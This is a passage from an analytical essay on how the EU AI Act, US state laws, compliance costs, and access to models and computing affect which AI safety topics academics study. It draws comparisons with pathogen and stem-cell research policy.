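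If the laboratory doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations. The Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ operations. A small fine-tuning project also uses far less than this threshold. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they make it unlikely that this laboratory is a provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of what "commercial activity" means.

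A group that trains a large model from scratch can't rely on the threshold for modifications. Wernick and Meding mention Bloom, an open model from an international research collaboration, as a possible general-purpose model. If its developers released such a model today, they would have to argue that the release was not commercial or accept the duties that remain for open-source models.

The laboratory's position also changes if it adds a chat page to its fine-tuned model, because the page makes the model part of a system. The open-source exemption doesn't remove transparency duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. A notice at the top of the page would meet that duty with almost no effort.

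### A demo of a hiring tool

The researcher who chose to study a hiring tool instead of small open models faces a more serious problem. Suppose the researcher's laboratory builds a program that ranks job applicants and puts a demo online so that readers of the paper can see how the ranking changes with an applicant's age. Employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The demo counts as a system because it has an interface, and the laboratory offers it under its own name. An open-source licence doesn't help, because the open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems.

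The laboratory's best argument is that the demo isn't intended as a hiring tool. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. The laboratory can make this argument if it describes the demo as a way to study discrimination, supplies invented applications and gives access only to researchers. It can also claim the exemption for systems whose sole purpose is research. A disclaimer alone would be much weaker, because providers must consider foreseeable misuse, and some recruiters would probably upload real applications if the demo let them and gave them a ranking.

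Offering the demo to recruiters could also count as putting it into service, which the Act defines as supply to a first user. The university could then no longer avoid the Act by arguing that its activity isn't commercial. If recruiters were using the demo on real applicants, the laboratory also couldn't rely on the exemption for testing before release, because Article 2(8) says the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

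A laboratory that wants to avoid these questions could publish the weights without the demo. If someone else then built them into a working hiring product, that person would normally be its provider. Even for complete systems, the Act transfers the provider's role to whoever later turns a system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then give the new one documentation and technical help, which the Omnibus describes in more detail than the 2024 text did. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system, which a laboratory could do in its release notes.

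### A system built with a company

Partners in a joint project may have different purposes. Suppose a university and a software firm build a system that helps doctors spot dangerous drug combinations. The academics want to publish a study, and the firm wants to sell the system. Because research isn't the project's sole purpose, Article 2(6) probably doesn't apply, even to the months the academics spend on basic questions. Both partners can still rely on Article 2(8) until they release the system or start testing it on real patients.

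If the firm later sells the system under its own name, the firm is the provider, even if the university wrote most of the code, because the definition includes anyone who has a system developed for them. The university would still be a supplier to a high-risk system, so the Act requires it and the firm to agree in writing what information and technical access the firm needs to comply. Suppliers who make a component public under an open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

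The greatest risk arises when the academics want to upload the system when their paper appears, perhaps a year before the firm is ready to sell it. If the upload counts as placing on the market, the project loses its Article 2(8) exemption that day. Wernick and Meding observe that this can happen even when everyone intends to comply before the commercial launch. A collaboration agreement can settle who may upload what, and when, but it can't change how the Act classifies the upload.

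Data protection law is more lenient about mixed purposes than the AI Act. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises new guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators. The guidelines list six signs that a project is scientific research, including a systematic method, independence from undue pressure, and results that others can verify. A project can still qualify if it lacks one of these signs or has commercial aims, and sharing results counts in its favour. The same joint project could therefore count as scientific research under data protection law when it handles patients' data, but fail the AI Act's "sole purpose" condition.

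### Fines and dates

The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. For most other breaches by providers, including breaches of the high-risk and transparency rules, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same limit. Authorities must keep penalties proportionate.

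For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher, and the Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies for all violations except prohibited practices. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, this reduces a €15 million limit to €3 million. Wernick and Meding want research institutions to have the same privileges as small companies, though they focus more on the Act's simplified procedures than on its fines.

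Wernick and Meding write that the fines are aimed mainly at companies but can reach public bodies such as universities. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public university in one country could be fined for conduct that would not be fined in another. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to prioritise enforcement against research organisations, but they expect legal departments to be cautious anyway.

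Many of the duties have not yet taken effect. The table compares the European Commission's (2025) timetable, published before the Omnibus, with the current one.

| Rules | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on abuse material and intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
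| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for most duties |
| High-risk uses, including hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main exception for transparency is that providers whose AI content generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models started a year later.

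The delay gives the laboratory with the hiring demo more than an extra year. A high-risk system on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption favours a demo that the laboratory abandons after publication over one that it keeps improving. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

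### American state laws

Most of these questions don't arise under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, because it covers only developers of very large models. The law calls them frontier developers and defines them as those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places further duties on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

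The richest American universities take in several times the revenue threshold, but the computing threshold excludes nearly all universities. If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a university with a thousand such chips would need about eight years of continuous work to reach 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory that fine-tunes a small open model or hosts a demo of a hiring tool is far below that threshold.

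The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, explicitly exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue threshold of $500 million. An explicit exemption would matter most to a university that trained a very large model on a company's computers. The university could exceed the computing threshold without paying for the chips, and would then need to show that the work was academic research to qualify for the exemption.

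## How compliance costs change what academics study

A university that qualifies for an exemption still has to spend time establishing that it does. That time is part of *k*, the compliance cost in the topic-choice formula, so a law can change what academics study even if it turns out not to apply to them.

### Four kinds of cost

Researchers whose work may fall under a law have to find out whether it does. A laboratory with a hiring demo, for example, has to determine whether the demo is an AI system, whether it is high-risk, and whether uploading it counts as placing it on the market. Wernick and Meding drew a flowchart to help researchers answer these questions, but it doesn't cover the transparency rules or the duties of people who only use a system.

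If the AI Act does apply, the provider of a high-risk system must plan its risk management in advance and maintain it for as long as the system exists, which for a research system would include the years after publication. The provider must also document design choices, the use of personal data and measures against bias. A doctoral student who built the system may have left the university long before these duties end.

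Delay can hurt researchers even when it involves no extra paperwork, because another team may publish first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, reports interviews in which scientists said the rules made joint work significantly slower by restricting who could receive organisms and enter laboratories.

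Legal risk is the chance of breaking a rule, perhaps by accident, multiplied by the damage that would follow. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student in Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and was left with a record that could keep him out of a military career. Many researchers in a survey that Morse cites worried that an inadvertent violation would harm their careers. The AI Act's penalties are fines, which would normally fall on the university as provider, so an individual AI researcher faces less personal risk.

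Much of this compliance work takes about the same time in a small organisation as in a large one. If it takes four researcher-months, a laboratory of five researchers loses nearly 7 per cent of its research time for the year, while a company with 500 loses less than 0.1 per cent. The company's lawyers probably know the law already and can reuse their analysis for the next version of the product, whereas the laboratory may need the analysis for only one paper.

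Universities also have lawyers, but research grants pay only part of their administrative costs. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* explains that since 1991, US federal rules have capped the rate at which universities can recover these costs at 26 per cent. A university already at the cap must pay for any additional compliance staff itself.

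### A rise from one month to four

The hypothetical researcher from earlier could test a hiring tool and release the model (topic A) or study small open models (topic B). The researcher preferred A, which was worth 4 researcher-months, to B, which was worth 3. Now suppose a new rule on hiring tools raises A's compliance cost. All the figures are invented.

| Compliance cost of topic A, in researcher-months | Before the rule | After the rule |
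|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a rule applies | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paperwork | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Delay | 0 | 1 |
| Legal risk | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total, *k* | 1 | 4 |

Delay hurts researchers because they compete to publish first. If being first is worth 16 months of credit and the delay raises a rival's chance of publishing first from 50 to about 56 per cent, the researcher loses about one month of expected credit. The legal risk could be a 1 per cent chance of a dispute that takes up 50 researcher-months.

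Testing complete hiring tools (topic A) is now worth 1 month to the researcher, and studying small open models (topic B) is worth 3, so the researcher switches to topic B. The rule has moved safety testing away from the regulated use without forbidding such tests. Work on small open models may still be useful, especially if companies build hiring tools from them, but it won't show how a complete tool ranks applicants.

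The researcher would have switched topics as soon as *k* passed 2, so a rule half as burdensome would have had the same effect. A colleague who valued topic A at 10 months would have stayed with it. The number of people who switch because of a rule therefore depends on how many were already close to indifferent, and the text of the rule doesn't show that.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so no study can yet have measured how they affect research once in force. Researchers might already be avoiding the topic in anticipation, which a count of papers could detect. Wernick and Meding estimate that the probability of the Act influencing research "could be higher than 50%", a judgement based on experience with data protection law. "Influencing" could mean anything from one delayed upload to an abandoned field. Wernick and Meding also point out that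 the EU did not review the Act's likely effect on academic research when drafting it. The closest measurements of how compliance costs affect researchers' choice of topics come from biology.

### More papers at a higher price

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the United States tightened its rules. According to Morse, the study excluded papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the rest with research funding. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. The last two columns of the table convert the study's figures into dollars per paper.

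| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the regulated pathogens had become two to five times as expensive. But research on the control pathogen also became about 1.5 times as expensive, for reasons unrelated to the rules. After adjusting for this, costs rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and only 1.5 for Ebola.

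Even these smaller increases may not be due to the rules. Morse objects that the study didn't account for what kind of research people were doing or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Universities were also making researchers charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, and a sudden increase can itself reduce papers per dollar, since new laboratories buy equipment and train staff before they publish much.

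A survey of researchers in 2004 and 2005, which Morse also cites, gives more direct evidence of the cost. About 40 per cent said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20 per cent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, so hostility to regulation doesn't fully explain the complaints.

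Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002 despite the compliance cost, with more papers, authors and newcomers, and that the research spread to more institutions. Several well-known scientists announced that they were giving up work on the regulated pathogens. Others replaced them, but many of the newcomers soon left. The value of grants, *G* in the formula, rose along with the compliance cost, so the study can't show how much research the same money would have produced without the rules.

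Rules on AI could drive more researchers away than the rules on pathogens did, even if they cost no more, because AI researchers can switch subjects more easily. Someone who studies language models can download a different one in an afternoon, whereas a specialist in anthrax can't answer the same questions with a harmless bacterium and may have spent years equipping a laboratory. Pathogen research also grew with generous funding, and a regulated AI topic may not grow without similar support.

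The American rules originally imposed the same controls on every listed organism, which made the less dangerous ones unnecessarily hard to study. After a 2010 presidential order, a federal panel identified the 13 riskiest, and the government set stricter security standards for those. The AI Act already distinguishes similarly between uses. Within the hiring category, however, it could treat a laboratory's public demo much like a product that thousands of employers use.

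### Leaving a topic and coming back

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in physically and organisationally separate laboratories. The second laboratory was a fixed cost, which is hardest for small groups to afford. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, the stem-cell researcher Fred Gage said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

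*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured how the policy affected later research. The study counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on embryonic stem cells each year, and did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that became prominent at about the same time but wasn't subject to the policy. If the American share of citations fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause. Comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one is called a difference-in-differences design.

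American research built on the stem-cell papers was 35 to 40 per cent below the level Furman and colleagues would have expected. The shortfall relative to other countries was about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, American output was no longer statistically distinguishable from output elsewhere.

Universities with more money recovered more fully. On average, output fell by about 33 per cent at the 25 leading research universities and by 46 per cent at other American institutions. The leading universities had recovered almost completely by the end of the period, but the others had not. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which helped pay for the separate facilities. Scientists also worked with colleagues abroad. Papers by teams of American and foreign scientists declined in 2001, but the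 policy had no detectable effect on them after that.

American output of stem-cell papers had already fallen by about half in 2001, although the policy came only in August and papers in this field appear six months to a year after a project begins. The government had stopped evaluating stem-cell grant applications after the 2000 election, and nobody knew what the new president would decide. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have caused some of the decline. If so, the unanswered questions about the AI Act's research exemptions could be discouraging some projects now.

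The study provides less evidence about where the missing researchers went. Furman and colleagues considered comparing embryonic stem cells with adult and animal stem cells, but rejected this as their main test because laboratories could easily switch between them. If American laboratories had switched, that comparison should have shown an even larger gap between the fields. Instead, the gap was smaller and was clear only in 2002 and 2003, possibly because many laboratories used several kinds of cell, so trouble with one disrupted work on the others. The method also can't track scientists who moved into unrelated fields. The study therefore offers good evidence that researchers leave a topic when it becomes more expensive, but not that they move to the nearest substitute, as the invented researcher does.

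Foreign partners may help AI researchers less than they helped stem-cell researchers. The stem-cell restriction applied to American federal money, so a partner in Israel or Singapore with separate funding could use any cell line that local law allowed. The AI Act also covers foreign providers, so a European laboratory can't avoid its requirements by asking an American partner to host its hiring demo if the demo is still available in Europe.

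AI researchers can also change direction much faster than stem-cell scientists, who took about three years to begin recovering, partly because they had to raise money and equip laboratories. An AI group could leave a regulated topic within weeks and return just as quickly once the law became clear. Annual publication counts might miss such a short absence.

### Unequal paperwork

The best-known American figure on research bureaucracy comes from *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), in which 13,453 leaders of federally funded projects estimated that they spent 42 per cent of their research time on meeting requirements instead of research. By 2018 the figure was 44 per cent, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. These figures are limited evidence about how academics choose topics, because a burden that is the same for every topic gives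 researchers no reason to prefer one to another.

Writing grant proposals, which is part of competing for money, accounts for 15.4 percentage points of the 42 per cent. Reports account for 7.6 points and other administration for the remaining 19.3. Only 26 per cent of those invited responded, and the people most annoyed by paperwork may have been the most eager to answer.

The few researchers with hardly any regular administrative duties estimated that they lost 31 per cent of their time, while those with the heaviest load estimated 46 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of special rules, because the first group also had less routine work on budgets and staff. Researchers with only the routine duties lost 40 per cent, while those who also had one special set of rules to follow, such as those on human subjects or laboratory animals, lost 43 per cent, a difference of about a week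 and a half in a full year of research.

The average added burden is enough to sway only a researcher nearly indifferent between two topics. But the average may understate the deterrent, because people who found the extra rules too burdensome may have stopped doing such research and dropped out of the comparison. In AI safety, the rules on human subjects would add to the burden of studying a chatbot's users, but not of running a benchmark on an open model.

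The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also apply to research on users, since chat logs often contain personal information. Wernick and Meding cite studies that report difficulties for biomedical research, cancer research and data science under the GDPR, and a survey in which only about one in six doctors said they were very familiar with the law, well after it was enacted. These findings suggest that researchers may take years to understand a new law, but they don't show that researchers changed topics because of it. A medical team that needs patients' records usually has to meet the law's requirements, whereas an AI group can often use artificial conversations instead of real ones. The GDPR may therefore affect the choice of topics more in AI than in medicine.

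### Topics that rules create

Regulation can also make a topic more attractive. A company that must document its training data and show that its system is accurate needs methods for doing both, and an academic who develops a widely used method will earn many citations. Suppose our researcher has a third option, topic C, developing a method for auditing hiring tools without releasing a tool. Before the rule, this topic was worth 2 months. If demand from companies and regulators raises its scientific credit by 2 months, it is now worth 4, and the researcher chooses it over small open models, which are worth 3.

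The AI Act has given legal scholars new topics. Wernick and Meding's paper is one example, and it cites other work on the Act's definition of an AI system, its technical standards and its regulatory sandboxes. These papers are not evidence that the law has increased research on auditing or fairness.

The publication counts by Strauss and colleagues also can't show whether the AI Act led to more papers on disclosure and auditing, because they give a single total for more than five years. The universities they cover are all American, so researchers there may have paid less attention to European rules. The growth of pathogen research after 2002 doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either, because the new rules and new funding arrived together.

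A test modeled on the stem-cell study could compare European and American papers on auditing before and after the EU proposed the Act, with an AI topic that the Act doesn't mention as the control. Titles and abstracts alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since researchers can describe existing work in the language of a new law to make it seem more relevant. Lawmakers may also base a duty on methods that academics have already developed, in which case the research would have influenced the rule.

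With Topic C, the researcher no longer has to release a hiring tool but still needs one to test the auditing method on, and the companies that sell such tools may not want to provide one.

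## How access to models and computing power limits topics

A company that runs its hiring tool on its own servers decides who may use it and what for. Its terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account, may forbid attempts to make the model misbehave, even though much safety testing consists of such attempts. Software that scans for misuse can close an account automatically, and it can't easily distinguish a professor testing for harmful answers from a customer who wants them. Some companies also check identities. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations for government-issued ID before their programs could use its most advanced models.

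These rules affect the choice of topic much as a compliance cost does, even if the company never refuses anyone access. In the invented example, auditing hiring tools was worth 4 researcher-months after the new rule, and studying small open models was worth 3. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the company closes the researcher's account halfway through, wasting six months of work. The expected loss is 1.2 months, so the audit's value falls to 2.8 and the researcher studies open models instead.

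### Levels of access

Researchers can have several kinds of access to a model, and each suits different safety questions.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Type messages, as any customer does | Does the product flatter its users? |
| Programming interface | Send thousands of prompts from a program | Does the model rank older applicants lower? |
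| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Does safety training survive later training? |
| Model weights | Examine and change the numbers inside the model | Which parts of the network produce a false answer? |
| Usage logs | Read what people asked and what the model replied | How often do people rely on it for medical advice? |

Researchers can use a chat window to test the product as customers see it, with the company's filters and hidden instructions in place, but collecting data this way is slow. Suppose a chatbot recommends 30 per cent of younger job applicants and 27 per cent of older ones with the same qualifications. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 3,500 applications from each group to detect that difference reliably. Typing in 7,000 applications at one a minute would take three working weeks. A program could send them in an afternoon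 and would cost about $70, assuming 1,000 tokens per application and $10 per million tokens, so permission is a bigger obstacle to this kind of study than money.

A programming interface usually lets researchers specify a version of the model, so others can repeat a test until the company retires that version. Fine-tuning through a company's service shows how further training changes a model's behaviour, but researchers need the weights to see what changed inside it. With a copy of the weights, they can also repeat an experiment indefinitely.

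A model's weights contain no record of how people used it, so someone with a complete copy may know less about how people come to depend on the model than a junior employee with access to the usage logs. Much of the missing research on released systems requires these logs or conversations that users choose to share, and better access to models won't provide either.

### The computing gap

Academics once trained most of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and classed a model as large if it was in the top quarter of its contemporaries for computing power. University laboratories produced about 65 per cent of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams working entirely in companies trained about 81 per cent of them.

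Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether computing power also affected topics, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" (the type of chip that trains most models), "billion" and "large-scale", and compared the counts with the share of papers by academic-only teams. A 10 per cent rise in computing words was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the academic-only share. In language modelling, the subfield closest to today's chatbots, the fall was 2.76 per cent.

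This is good evidence that academic-only teams are rarer where research needs more computing, but weaker evidence that the cost of computing drove academics away. These teams' share of a topic also falls when companies start publishing on it or when academics add a company co-author, even if no academic leaves. Companies had commercial reasons to enter language research during those years. The word list is also crude, since "size", "days" and "deeper" can appear in the abstract of a study that used little computing. However, Besiroglu and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the list did not change the general pattern.

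They also estimated, from 94 conference papers that presented new models, that an all-academic team had about an 81 per cent chance of releasing its code, compared with about 49 per cent for an all-company team. The sample is small, so the exact difference is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, outsiders can check less of the work, as well as build less of it themselves, when large-scale research moves into companies.

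By late 2024, companies had far more computing power than universities. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) reports that academics with any access to GPUs typically had between one and eight. Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, in the same week that Meta announced a purchase of 350,000.

Safety topics differ greatly in how much computing power they need. A researcher can audit a hiring tool through a programming interface without owning a GPU, while studying how a small network stores facts takes a few GPUs. But someone who wants to know whether a dangerous tendency appears only in very large models, or when in training it appears, may have to train several large models from scratch. No university can afford to do that at the scale of the leading companies, so an academic with such a question usually has to join a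 company, work with one or choose a smaller question.

Working with a company may also change which questions academics study. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied AI papers with published code and found that mixed teams of academics and company researchers leaned towards the companies' research questions and working practices. Their papers and code were also more successful. The academics who joined these teams may already have shared the companies' interests, so the comparison doesn't prove that working with companies changed those interests. Purely academic studies still made up most of the literature and differed clearly from those with company authors.

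### Public computing programmes

The main American attempt to narrow the gap is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models from public and private suppliers. It has run as a pilot since January 2024. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that it has supported more than 800 projects, with over 25 private partners, but still has no permanent legal status. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it that status.

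California Compute, a non-profit that campaigns for public computing, estimates that the pilot has the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s and considers this insufficient. If all 800 projects ran at once and shared the chips equally, each would have about six. If all the chips instead worked on a single model, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, they would take about 19 months to reach the computing threshold in California's SB 53. Klyman and colleagues report that Switzerland, a far smaller country than the United States, offers academics more than 10,000 H100s through its national supercomputing centre, about twice the American pilot's estimated capacity.

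Two federal programmes announced in 2026 will add less computing power than their budgets suggest. In August, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs. CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) gives the expected awards as $4 million to $12 million over five years, with proposals due on 4 November. The federal money pays for coordination, training and teaching materials, while universities, states, charities and companies are supposed to provide the computing power. A region with a rich university and a generous state government can therefore build a much larger hub than a region without them.

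The second programme is an operations centre for the national resource. The centre will cost $35 million over five years. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the centre's work as running a national portal, supporting users and coordinating the suppliers. This should save researchers time, but the funding doesn't pay for chips.

Neither programme is specifically for AI safety. The hubs are meant to help scientists use AI in their own fields, so a group that wants to find faults in language models may compete for computing time with biologists and physicists. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public computing to go first to research that companies are likely to neglect, including work on understanding large models and making them safer. They also suggested that the national resource could set common rules for outside researchers' access to companies' closed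 models. UC San Diego's list of the new centre's tasks doesn't include setting such rules.

California's plan is closer to what they had in mind, but the state left it out of the 2026 budget. SB 53 set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which California Compute says can begin only when the legislature funds it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed the planned consortium, with the state agency's approval, and is preparing the report due by 1 January 2027. The non-profit behind the work has been asking for donations through the Manifund page *calcompute framework report research funding*.

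On 16 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended a publicly owned CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. It proposed funding this with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside auditors. The advantage over company grants is that companies would fund independent testing without choosing the testers. But the income would depend on how much auditing companies buy, and the legislature has not yet approved any part of the plan.

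More computing power doesn't give researchers access to models that companies refuse to release. CalCompute could help a university examine an open model or build its own, but testing a closed model would still require the company's cooperation or a law compelling the company to cooperate.

### What open models make possible

Open models let academics run experiments without asking permission for each one or paying to train a model themselves. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers studied it so intensively that the work became known as "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers on BERT and its relatives at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, about 3 per cent of the total and more than three times as many as in 2019.

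A model that is free to download can still be too big for a researcher to run. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. It fits on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion parameters needs 25 of these GPUs, far more than most academics have. Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the memory needed, but the researcher is then studying a slightly altered model.

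The strongest open models trail the strongest closed ones, so a tendency that appears only at the frontier may be missing from the models academics can download. Results on an open model also won't show how a closed product's filters behave. Companies can influence what gets studied by choosing what to release. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that Meta released its OPT models partly in the hope that outsiders would help with robustness, bias and toxicity. Those topics are useful, but the release made them easier to study than topics that depend on what Meta kept private.

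Universities that run open models for their own students could eventually gain usage logs, which would be more useful to researchers than the models' weights. Researchers could study the logs with students' consent and an ethics board's approval. A campus ChatGPT licence gives them little more than the chat interface. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, while the University of California has announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. The colleges' reasons are cost and choice of supplier, so access to usage logs would be a side benefit.

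### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Researchers who study closed models without an invitation still risk a ban. In June 2025, a working group commissioned by Governor Newsom concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies "disincentivize safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers". The group called for a safe harbour, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

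*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test systems in good faith and follow published rules for reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise probably matters more to most academics, because a company can end a project by closing an account without going to court.

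The protection doesn't oblige a company to hand over weights or logs, or to let anyone try an unreleased model. It also doesn't cover a tester who steals users' data, harms other people or ignores the rules on disclosure. Our researcher could therefore audit a hiring tool that is already on sale without fear of a ban, but couldn't demand access to the next version before its release.

Companies worry that people planning fraud or an attack would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that a university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, or someone outside the company could review suspensions afterwards. This is a convincing answer for academics whose universities can check their projects, but it is less helpful to skilled hobbyists with no institution. It also doesn't deal with accidents, since an honest tester who obtains instructions for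 making a weapon can still lose control of them. Companies therefore have a reasonable case for tighter rules on the most dangerous subjects.

Longpre and colleagues followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of problems and protect those who send them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because models from different companies often have the same weakness, and reporting it to only one company may leave users of the others exposed.

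AI safety testers have only partial legal protection. Several AI companies have promised not to sue people who report conventional security flaws, but biased or manipulative answers don't count as such flaws. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety testers from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the testers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

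The broadest commitment is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help providers show they comply with the AI Act. Providers of models with systemic risk that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

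The company still selects the evaluators, although it has to publish its criteria. The promise also appears to protect only people the company has admitted, so a doctoral student who opens an account may have no more protection than before. California hasn't added protection for these researchers. The state's November 2026 recommendations, as listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees but include no safe harbour for outside researchers.

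### Models that only selected testers can use

Safe harbours protect people who already have access, so they don't help when a company withholds part of a model. In September 2026 OpenAI classed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability and restricted its full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

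A university security group without access to the unrestricted model can still study the public model's refusals. For example, it could measure how often the public model turns down a harmless question from someone trying to protect a hospital's network. But it can't test what the model would do without the restrictions, so it can't check whether OpenAI has rated the danger correctly or whether the full version is as useful to defenders as the company hopes.

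OpenAI has a good reason for the restriction, since malicious users could do serious damage with a model that can attack computer networks. But it means other scientists have to trust the selected testers. If two independent teams had the same access, each could at least check the other's results. The EU code partly provides for this by giving some evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, though a company can set stricter selection criteria for that version.

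Universities may find those criteria hard to meet. A company admitting only a few testers will probably prefer organisations that defend important networks and can keep the model secure, while a university laboratory has a duty to publish and students who come and go. Some universities already run secure laboratories for defence work and could qualify. The rest may have to do their cyber research on weaker models.

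### Evaluators inside the companies

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several industry leaders endorsed the call. One of his proposals would give outsiders much closer access to models by having them work inside companies as embedded evaluators and assess the models there. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

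Someone inside a company could study questions that can't be studied through an outside account, such as how a model's behaviour changes during training or whether managers act on a worrying test result. The evaluator's contract determines how much of this reaches the public. A company that chooses its evaluators can avoid a harsh critic without breaking its pledge. If a company can end the arrangement, even a fair evaluator has a reason to be tactful. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. A university researcher with a permanent post can more easily risk losing access, but a younger colleague whose next three papers depend on it may be unable to take that risk.

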